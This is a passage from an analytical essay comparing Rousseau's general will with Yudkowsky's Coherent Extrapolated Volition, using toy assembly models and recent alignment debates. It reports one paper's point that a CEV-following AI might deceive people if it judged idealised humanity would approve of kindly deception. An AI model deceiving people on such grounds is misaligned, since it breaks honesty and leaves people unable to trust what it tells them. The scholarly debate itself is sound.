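Removing the lottery is the simplest repair, but according to Cederborg it would let a bloc of 51 per cent that agrees about everything do anything it liked to the other 49 per cent, even if the bloc barely cared about doing so. In ordinary politics, fear of resistance or civil war might restrain such a majority, but it would not if a superintelligence carried out the majority's wishes.

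A second repair keeps the lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, which rules out Hell. Cederborg replies that this rules out everything else too, because among billions of people somebody will object to whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing. For example, a fanatic who thinks that heretics must suffer is worse off, by his own standards, if the AI makes them happy. Unless extrapolation changes the mind of every such person, the AI has no permissible option.

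A third approach drops the bargaining. It rescales each person's satisfaction scores to have the same variance, then adds them up. This supplies the common unit that the 2004 text lacks, but it gives more weight to people with very narrow wishes. Cederborg imagines a man called Bob who wants one outcome and regards all others as equally worthless. Suppose there are *N* outcomes, and an ordinary person thinks half of them good and half bad. If everyone's scores are rescaled to a variance of 1, the gap between good and bad outcomes is 2 for the ordinary person, while the gap between Bob's preferred outcome and the rest is about √*N*. With a million outcomes, Bob counts for as much as 500 people. With 10²¹ he outweighs everyone on Earth, and a superintelligence would have far more outcomes to choose from.

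In the 2023 article, Cederborg proposes restricting which wishes count. If a wish is about a man called Steve, the AI should ignore it unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI's considering it. This excludes the fanatics' wish to punish Steve, so they can no longer use it as a threat. This repair is the most promising of the four, but someone would have to decide which wishes are about Steve. A wish to divert a river through his field might count as about Steve or only about the river. The rule also protects only the people whose volitions the AI extrapolates, so it wouldn't prevent the 80 per cent in Yudkowsky's example from creating new beings to torture them.

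Arbital has a separate plan in case the majority is selfish. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition, then check whether the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors accept the result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again but leave out the parts of people's volitions that would act without any concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volitions rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

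The page defends leaving out the selfish parts by arguing that someone who would have ignored everybody else can't complain when others ignore him. Leaving those parts out might also remove the fanatics. But in 2004 Yudkowsky had allowed the programmers to shut the process down, not to steer it, and running a second extrapolation with some wishes removed is at least partly steering.

### The proposal in 2026

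Much of the recent debate concerns how bad people's extrapolated volitions would be. Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that dictators do many terrible things to keep power and would have no reason to do them once their power was secure. Habryka thinks that even a man who wanted to torture his enemies forever would do limited harm, unless he also wanted to create huge numbers of new people to torture. Commenters replied that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that religious zealots might still want a Hell after they stopped believing in God.

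Habryka uses "CEV" for one person's extrapolated volition, so the question of coherence between people doesn't arise. He holds that people whose idealised wishes would be terrible are rare, but this gives limited reassurance about the parliament, because even a few such people are enough to pose a problem when the fallback is a random dictator. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they aren't under pressure. This matches the share in Yudkowsky's example, but someone with more sadism than empathy needn't want Hell for everyone else.

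Other writers doubt that people have a common volition. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal for humanity that an AI could help people discover, and holds that people have the particular morality of their own culture. It objects to a story in Yudkowsky's text, which it interprets as showing Islamist programmers and an atheist programmer discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition. In the story, they agree only on the method, and the Islamists still expect it to favour Islam. The criticism applies more to Yudkowsky's hopes than to his rule, under which the AI does nothing if people's volitions don't agree.

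*Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It proposes starting from many people and organisations pursuing different goals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that human values do not define a unique, fixed target. Somebody has to choose what kind of thing the AI should follow, then find out what people want, and then account for changes in what they want. CEV is meant to leave the last two tasks to the AI, but the programmers still choose the initial definition of a volition, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004.

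*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, shares CEV's preference for idealised wishes but objects that it is "volitional all the way down". An AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve of some kindly deception. The paper would instead fix a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no volition could override. Yudkowsky's remark about getting three out of ten rights wrong applies here too. The paper replies that almost any goal depends on these four things, which makes them safer to fix than a list of final values, though it concedes that honesty isn't guaranteed to serve every goal.

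CEV still seems to have no mathematical definition. Formal research has instead studied how to combine the preferences people actually express, which doesn't require predicting what they would want if they knew more. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work on AI systems that learn from annotators, who typically see two responses to a request and pick the better one. When annotators disagree, the system that learns to score responses has to combine their preferences, and researchers can test its method against the kinds of conditions Arrow used. Even a fair scoring method doesn't guarantee that the AI trained on those scores will treat people's preferences fairly.

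Arbital suggests giving the first superintelligence a limited task that removes the immediate danger from AI, rather than CEV. It adds that people could agree beforehand to make CEV the goal of the second.

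## Whether the coherence rule repeats Rousseau's cancelling

Nobody seems to have compared Rousseau's cancelling with CEV's coherence rule in detail, so the comparison has to start from the two original texts. Several authors have connected Rousseau with AI, but to address other questions.

Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, suggests using generative AI to collect citizens' opinions and find policies that everyone can accept. Kim argues that Rousseau gave no objective way to check whether a law expresses the general will, and that an AI without party loyalties might judge this more impartially than politicians do. The AI would work from stated opinions and past cases, whereas CEV starts from what people would want if they knew more. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI*, treats AI mainly as a threat to the general will, partly because it moves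 public debate into private hands.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes closer. It describes social contract theory as a forerunner of AI alignment and treats Rousseau's gap between the sum of individual wills and the general will as a problem of combining preferences. Rousseau's cancelling and CEV's coherence rule are both answers to that problem.

### Three rules on the same figures

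In the assembly of five, let *S* be a proposal's total gain to the people who benefit and *O* its total loss to the people who lose. Three rules can then decide whether to keep the proposal:

- Netting keeps it if *S* − *O* is above 0.
- The common-core reading keeps it if every person gains.
- A simple model of CEV keeps it if *S* − *kO* is above *T*, where *k* is a number greater than 1 and *T* is a threshold.

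The factor *k* stands for Yudkowsky's requirement that countering coherence should be easier than creating it. The threshold is how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. The model is only an illustration, because Yudkowsky gave no formula. The table uses a factor of 3 and a threshold of 0, and treats the five people's present figures as if they were extrapolated wishes. In the last row, Emma lives on a hill and would lose 1 from the dyke.

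| Proposal | *S* | *O* | Netting | Common core | CEV model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyke | 10 | 0 | 10, kept | Kept | 10, kept |
| Tariff | 6 | 6 | 0, dropped | Dropped | −12, dropped |
| Festival | 6 | 2 | 4, kept | Dropped | 0, dropped |
| Dyke, Emma on a hill | 8 | 1 | 7, kept | Dropped | 5, kept |

The model and the common-core reading both drop the festival, but for different reasons. The common-core reading would drop it however little David and Emma disliked it, while the model drops it because their loss of 2 counts as 6, which exactly offsets the others' gain. If they lost half as much, the festival would score 3 and pass. When Emma lives on a hill, the model gives the same result as netting, because her loss of 1 is small compared with her neighbours' gain of 8.

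The festival is a borderline case, so the result depends heavily on the factor. With a factor of 2 it would score 2 and pass, and with a factor of 4 it would score −2. The 2004 text gives no reason to choose 3 over 2 or 4.

With a factor of 1 and a threshold of 0, the model only nets support against opposition. As the factor grows, less and less opposition is enough to block a proposal, until only proposals that nobody opposes can pass. This limit is close to the common-core reading but slightly less strict, because a proposal worth 2 to Anna and 0 to the other four would pass even though those four are indifferent to it.

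A threshold of 2 or more would block that proposal, and a threshold of 10 or more would block even the dyke, which all five want. The coherence rule allows thresholds this high because it requires more agreement for actions that rule out more possible futures. Under netting and the common-core reading, a proposal that benefits everyone always passes.

The coherence rule also gives less weight to wishes that are less settled. Suppose David and Emma object to the festival but would also complain if the town had none. If the AI halves the weight of their opposition because they are muddled, *O* falls to 1 and the festival passes. Neither reading of Rousseau distinguishes muddled opposition from settled opposition.

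Rousseau's pluses and minuses destroy one another, which suggests that equal amounts cancel. In the model, one minus removes three pluses. Cancelling equal amounts would leave the festival with a score of 4, but the model gives it 0.

### Present interests and idealised wishes

Rousseau's sentence starts from citizens' current private wills, provided the citizens are sufficiently informed. This condition resembles CEV's first correction, knowing more. When Fred learns that the diamond is in box B, he changes his choice of box but still prefers having a diamond to not having one. A single preference ordering and better information are enough to explain the change.

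The correction that makes people more like the people they wish to be goes further. Fred wants to kill Steve, but a Fred without hatred would be horrified by the idea. These are two different orderings, and CEV follows the second. This makes it closer to Arrow's two orderings than to Runciman and Sen's single ordering with enforcement. In Runciman and Sen's account, Anna could support the levy for the dyke without changing. CEV could also support a levy that Anna opposes now if she would accept it after becoming the person she wishes to be, but the AI would have to be right about who that person is.

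The coherence rule also lacks Rousseau's requirement that a law apply to everyone. Suppose everyone except Anna contributes to the dyke. Compared with having no dyke, she gains 4 and the other four gain 1 each, so the total gain is 8 and nobody loses. This plan passes the model, as does the general levy, which has a total gain of 10. Rousseau would reject the plan that exempts Anna because, in his view, a law can't name the person it exempts.

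Yudkowsky does apply a similar test, but to the choice of procedure. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete people's own names from any advice they give him about what an AI should do. Someone who can't ask for the world for himself has to recommend a general policy, and few people would recommend giving the world to Dennis. Citizens in Rousseau's assembly are in much the same position when they vote on a law for "each" person. But Rousseau applies the test to every law, whereas Yudkowsky applies it once, before the AI starts comparing wishes.

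Rousseau also required that citizens not communicate, whereas CEV includes their predicted influence on one another. Yudkowsky adds that CEV might leave out influences not worth following, such as the most appealing trashy television. Such a filter is closer to the narrow reading of Rousseau's ban, which still allows discussion. But if a persuasive minority would convert everyone else in the predicted future, CEV would count the result as agreement, even if people had not judged independently.

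One can choose the inputs and the rule separately. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a "Condorcet AI", which starts from extrapolated wishes, as CEV does, but combines them by voting. If one option would beat every other in a one-to-one vote, the AI chooses it. If the five people's wishes stayed the same after extrapolation, this AI would hold the festival, because the festival wins 3–2. An ordinary assembly could instead apply the coherence rule to its members' present wishes, for instance by counting each objection three times.

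Rousseau's citizens also have to take part in the decision. *Beyond Personhood* (2024), which applies his three kinds of will to AI alignment, holds that people can't just supply data for the general will, but must each recommit to the result and accept it. CEV only predicts that they would. Similarly, on Hatch's account the people haven't willed a particular law until they decide on it together, so even a perfect prediction of their vote wouldn't count as their decision.

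*Three General Wills in Rousseau* also identifies in Rousseau an implicit will that a collective can have. According to the article, this is the only conception of the general will in his *Discourse on Political Economy*, and he turned to declared and personal wills instead in the *Social Contract*. The implicit will is a better match for CEV, because CEV requires no declaration.

Yudkowsky sees some value in participation. He writes that people's direct votes could determine the outcome once they are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. He would also enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part in the extrapolation, but he thinks CEV could probably work without this, whereas Rousseau thought lawmaking couldn't work without participation.

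### Cohering first or extrapolating first

The AI in CEV extrapolates each person's wishes and then looks for agreement. Rousseau's sentence has a short version of the same order, since the citizens are informed before their wills cancel. The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues for the reverse, finding humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolating it afterwards. It gives the example of a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. Their beliefs hardly affect whether they are polite or kind in everyday life. The beliefs matter more when they vote or give to charity, and most when they imagine redesigning the universe, because each person's ideal universe would be terrible for the others. If extrapolation moves people toward such large ideals, it makes agreement harder.

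Two changes to the assembly of five show how the order could matter. Suppose that after long reflection Emma would come to believe that nobody should tame a river, so the dyke would be worth −4 to her instead of +2. Suppose also that David and Emma dislike the festival only because they expect it to last all night. If they knew it would end at sunset, it would be worth +1 to each of them.

| Proposal | Score on present wishes | Score on extrapolated wishes | Cohering first | Extrapolating first |
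|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyke | 10 | 8 − 3 × 4 = −4 | Kept | Dropped |
| Festival | 6 − 3 × 2 = 0 | 8 | Dropped | Kept |

The dyke supports the post's argument, because the assembly agrees now and would disagree later. The festival supports the usual order, because David and Emma's objection rests on a mistake, and cohering first would drop the festival before anyone corrected it. Which problem is more common depends on whether people disagree mainly about facts or about ideals. The post also doesn't explain how to extrapolate a shared wish once the AI has found one. The five might want a cheaper dyke after learning more engineering, but they would disagree again if the extrapolation also included Emma's later beliefs.

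One commenter on the post, apparently Yudkowsky, argues that the conflict between ideologies comes from a mistaken picture of extrapolation. The AI would model the fundamentalist as expecting the same consequences from each action as the AI expects, rather than tell him that God doesn't exist and predict an angry argument. He would then judge particular situations he might live through, and his abstract ideals would matter only where they applied to those situations. In a later reply, the commenter says he hadn't formulated the issue explicitly when he proposed CEV and is still unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges.

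This helps with ideals that depend on false expectations, but less with Emma's, because she might know exactly what the dyke would do to the river and object for that reason.

Other commenters disagreed about how deep everyday agreement goes. One thought that people agree more when reality constrains them, and another answered that living among others makes people's behaviour converge, but not necessarily their values. For example, if a fine makes all five people contribute to the levy for the dyke, each might still prefer to be exempt. An AI that looked for coherence in present behaviour could mistake the effect of the fine for a shared wish. Another commenter expected extrapolation to increase agreement because people have become more cooperative over time, but someone objected that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends.

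A commenter on the post proposed a third method, under which the AI would act only on what a group's present wishes and its extrapolated wishes have in common. People couldn't easily tell whether the AI had extrapolated their wishes correctly, so requiring their present agreement would give them some control. In the example, this method would drop both the dyke and the festival. Of the three methods, it protects best against errors in extrapolation but leaves the AI with the least to do.

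Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this uncertainty in 2004. He let the AI try a second order, and he wanted people's medium-distance wishes to agree without conflicting with long-distance vetoes. Emma's distant-future self could still block the dyke, although she couldn't by herself make the town do anything.

### Interests, errors and wishes

Under netting, one person's interest cancels another's. In the jury reading, people's errors cancel and leave the right answer. CEV also deals with errors, but the AI corrects each person's errors before it compares people's wishes. The only interference left is disagreement between the corrected wishes.

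Correcting each person works better than cancelling when everyone makes the same mistake. If an old flood mark misleads every citizen, averaging their views can't remove the error, but an AI that knows the true height can remove it from everyone's volition.

But the AI might make errors of its own that affect every volition in the same way. Yudkowsky writes that forbidding it to simulate people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious might create "systematic biases" in its predictions. Including more people doesn't cancel biases of this kind.

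The same passage is where CEV most resembles the jury theorem. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI might predict some wishes of a whole population much more reliably than those of one person. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with a proposition, but unsure about any particular person. The unpredictable parts of individual volitions would offset one another, as independent errors do in a large jury.

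If each person independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, about 2,700 people would be enough to give this range. With 8 billion people, the range would shrink to about a thousandth of a percentage point on either side of 80. An uncertainty of two percentage points across all humanity must therefore come mostly from a shared source of error, such as a flaw in the AI's model of human nature. Shared evidence limits the accuracy of a large jury in the same way.

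Adding competent voters to a jury makes its majority more likely to be right. In CEV, larger numbers make the AI more certain of its prediction that about 80 per cent of people would agree, but they don't raise that share or show that those people are right.

The jury theorem needs a right answer that doesn't depend on the vote. CEV has one for questions of fact, such as which box contains the diamond. *Position* points out that extrapolation presupposes accuracy, which people can check against the outside world. For questions about what to aim at, CEV has no standard beyond what people would want. If CEV were a hidden goal, as *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes it, it would be more like a jury's verdict. But Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single grand moral theory to find, and he expected people to reach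 the answer by making the decision.

Yudkowsky and Rousseau also draw different conclusions from being outvoted. Rousseau's citizen learns that he was mistaken about the general will. Yudkowsky writes that "a CEV has no moral authority", and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. His own volition might simply differ from humanity's.

CEV's imagery is closer to Rousseau than its rule is. Yudkowsky compares the wishes of people who love everyone to the photons in a laser, whose waves are in step. A hundred equal waves in step combine into a wave a hundred times as high. If their timing is random, they typically combine into one only about ten times as high, which is the same square-root effect as in the vector reading.

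Yudkowsky's phrase about wishes that "cohere rather than interfere" suggests Rousseau's subtraction more strongly than Yudkowsky's explanation of the phrase does. Waves in opposite phases interfere by cancelling one for one. Support and opposition cancel in the same way under netting, but not under the coherence rule.

### What happens when nothing survives

None of the three rules keeps the tariff. For Runciman and Sen too, the general will requires nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss. An assembly with the tariff on its agenda still has to decide, even if it only votes the proposal down. With Emma abstaining, the vote is tied at 2–2, so the town needs a casting vote, a coin toss or a rule that ties change nothing. Rousseau allowed a majority of one to settle urgent business.

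CEV doesn't act on the tariff unless people's wishes about it cohere. Inaction is less of a failure for CEV than it would be for an assembly, since the five can still meet and vote. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work for it. He also suggested that any later arrangement should be a few background rules that people could understand, rather than management of the details of their lives. A legitimate state, however, needs the general will for all its laws, so agreement on the dyke alone wouldn't be enough for Rousseau's citizens, though it might be for CEV.

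The two proposals are more alike when people agree on nothing. Rousseau thought such people couldn't form a society, and in CEV the AI would stop without acting. In both cases, there is no basis for acting on everyone's behalf without agreement, though people without a state still have to live next to one another.

Another commenter on the forum post suggested applying CEV to each community separately instead of to humanity as a whole. This would not settle the tariff, because the weavers would agree to have it and the cloth sellers would agree not to, but they trade in the same town. The separate groups would resemble Rousseau's partial associations. Someone also replied that people might later find a reason to regret the division and be unable to undo it.

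### Whether leaving things alone is neutral

Under the CEV model, whether the town ends up with a festival depends on whether it already has one. If there is no festival, the proposal to start one scores 0 and fails. If there is one, the proposal to abolish it also fails, because David and Emma gain 2 and the others lose 6, giving a score of 2 − 18 = −16. Under netting, starting the festival totals 4 and abolishing it totals −4, so the town should have a festival whether or not it already holds one.

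For the tariff, the starting point matters even more.

| Starting point | Proposal | Score in the CEV model | Result | Who gets what they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | Introduce it | 6 − 18 = −12 | No tariff | Clara and David |
| Tariff in force | Abolish it | 6 − 18 = −12 | Tariff stays | Anna and Boris |

Netting gives 0 for both proposals, so it needs a default here as well. The coherence rule makes the default decide many more cases.

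A defender of CEV can say that this treats the two sides equally. If the weavers and the cloth sellers exchanged places, the scores would be the same. Neither the AI nor its programmers prefer cloth sellers to weavers, and whoever benefits does so because of what people had already decided. The result is also easier to reverse. If the AI doesn't impose the tariff, the assembly can introduce it next year, but if a superintelligence imposed it, the assembly might never be able to remove it.

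The default also avoids giving the programmers another choice. To add a rule for breaking ties, they would have to decide whether to favour need, merit or the larger group, or to toss a coin. Yudkowsky wanted them to make as few such decisions as possible, for the same reason that he refused to write a list of rights into the AI.

The opposite argument starts from the same table. When there is no tariff, inaction is worth 3 more to Clara and 3 less to Anna than the alternative. Suppose Clara and David got the tariff abolished last year by buying Emma's vote. If the AI then does nothing, it preserves the result of the bribe. A rule can therefore treat both sides equally and still preserve an advantage that one of them gained unfairly.

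Rousseau gives some support to this argument. In Book III, chapter 11, he says the sovereign continually confirms the laws it could repeal but doesn't. If the power to change a law is enough to make inaction a decision, a superintelligence would be responsible for almost everything it left alone. But Rousseau's sovereign also has the right to repeal laws, while Yudkowsky's plan gives the AI no mandate to act where wishes don't cohere. A bystander who could overthrow a bad government doesn't confirm its laws by failing to do so.

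That defence is weaker once the AI has acted on something else. Suppose the dyke also keeps the road to the port open in winter, so more foreign cloth arrives and Anna and Boris each lose 2 a year. If the AI builds the dyke and leaves the tariff alone, having no tariff is worse for the weavers than it was before, so the AI can't claim to have left the cloth trade as it was.

Leaving the matter to the assembly doesn't give both sides an equal start either. Suppose someone proposes a coin toss to decide whether there should be a tariff. Starting from no tariff, the toss is worth 1.5 each to Anna and Boris and −1.5 each to Clara and David, who therefore have good reason to refuse. If the tariff were already in force, Anna and Boris would refuse instead. The coherence rule wouldn't introduce the coin toss either, since the toss scores 3 − 9 = −6. The flaw Yudkowsky later acknowledged in the parliament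 of volitions also lay in its starting point, a random dictator. The starting point doesn't cause this problem in Arbital's pizza toppings example.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this criticism in 2004, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The default is neutral in that it doesn't depend on who the weavers and cloth sellers are. Its effects aren't neutral, but neither are those of a vote or a coin toss. The stronger argument for the default is that it keeps a superintelligence from settling disputes that people could settle themselves. This argument weakens as more of what happens to people depends on the AI.

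An AI following CEV could also check whether people would agree on a way to settle disputes like the one over the tariff. The weavers and cloth sellers might accept a procedure for future conflicts, since none of them knows which side the default will favour next time. If they couldn't agree on a procedure either, the AI would leave the tariff unchanged.
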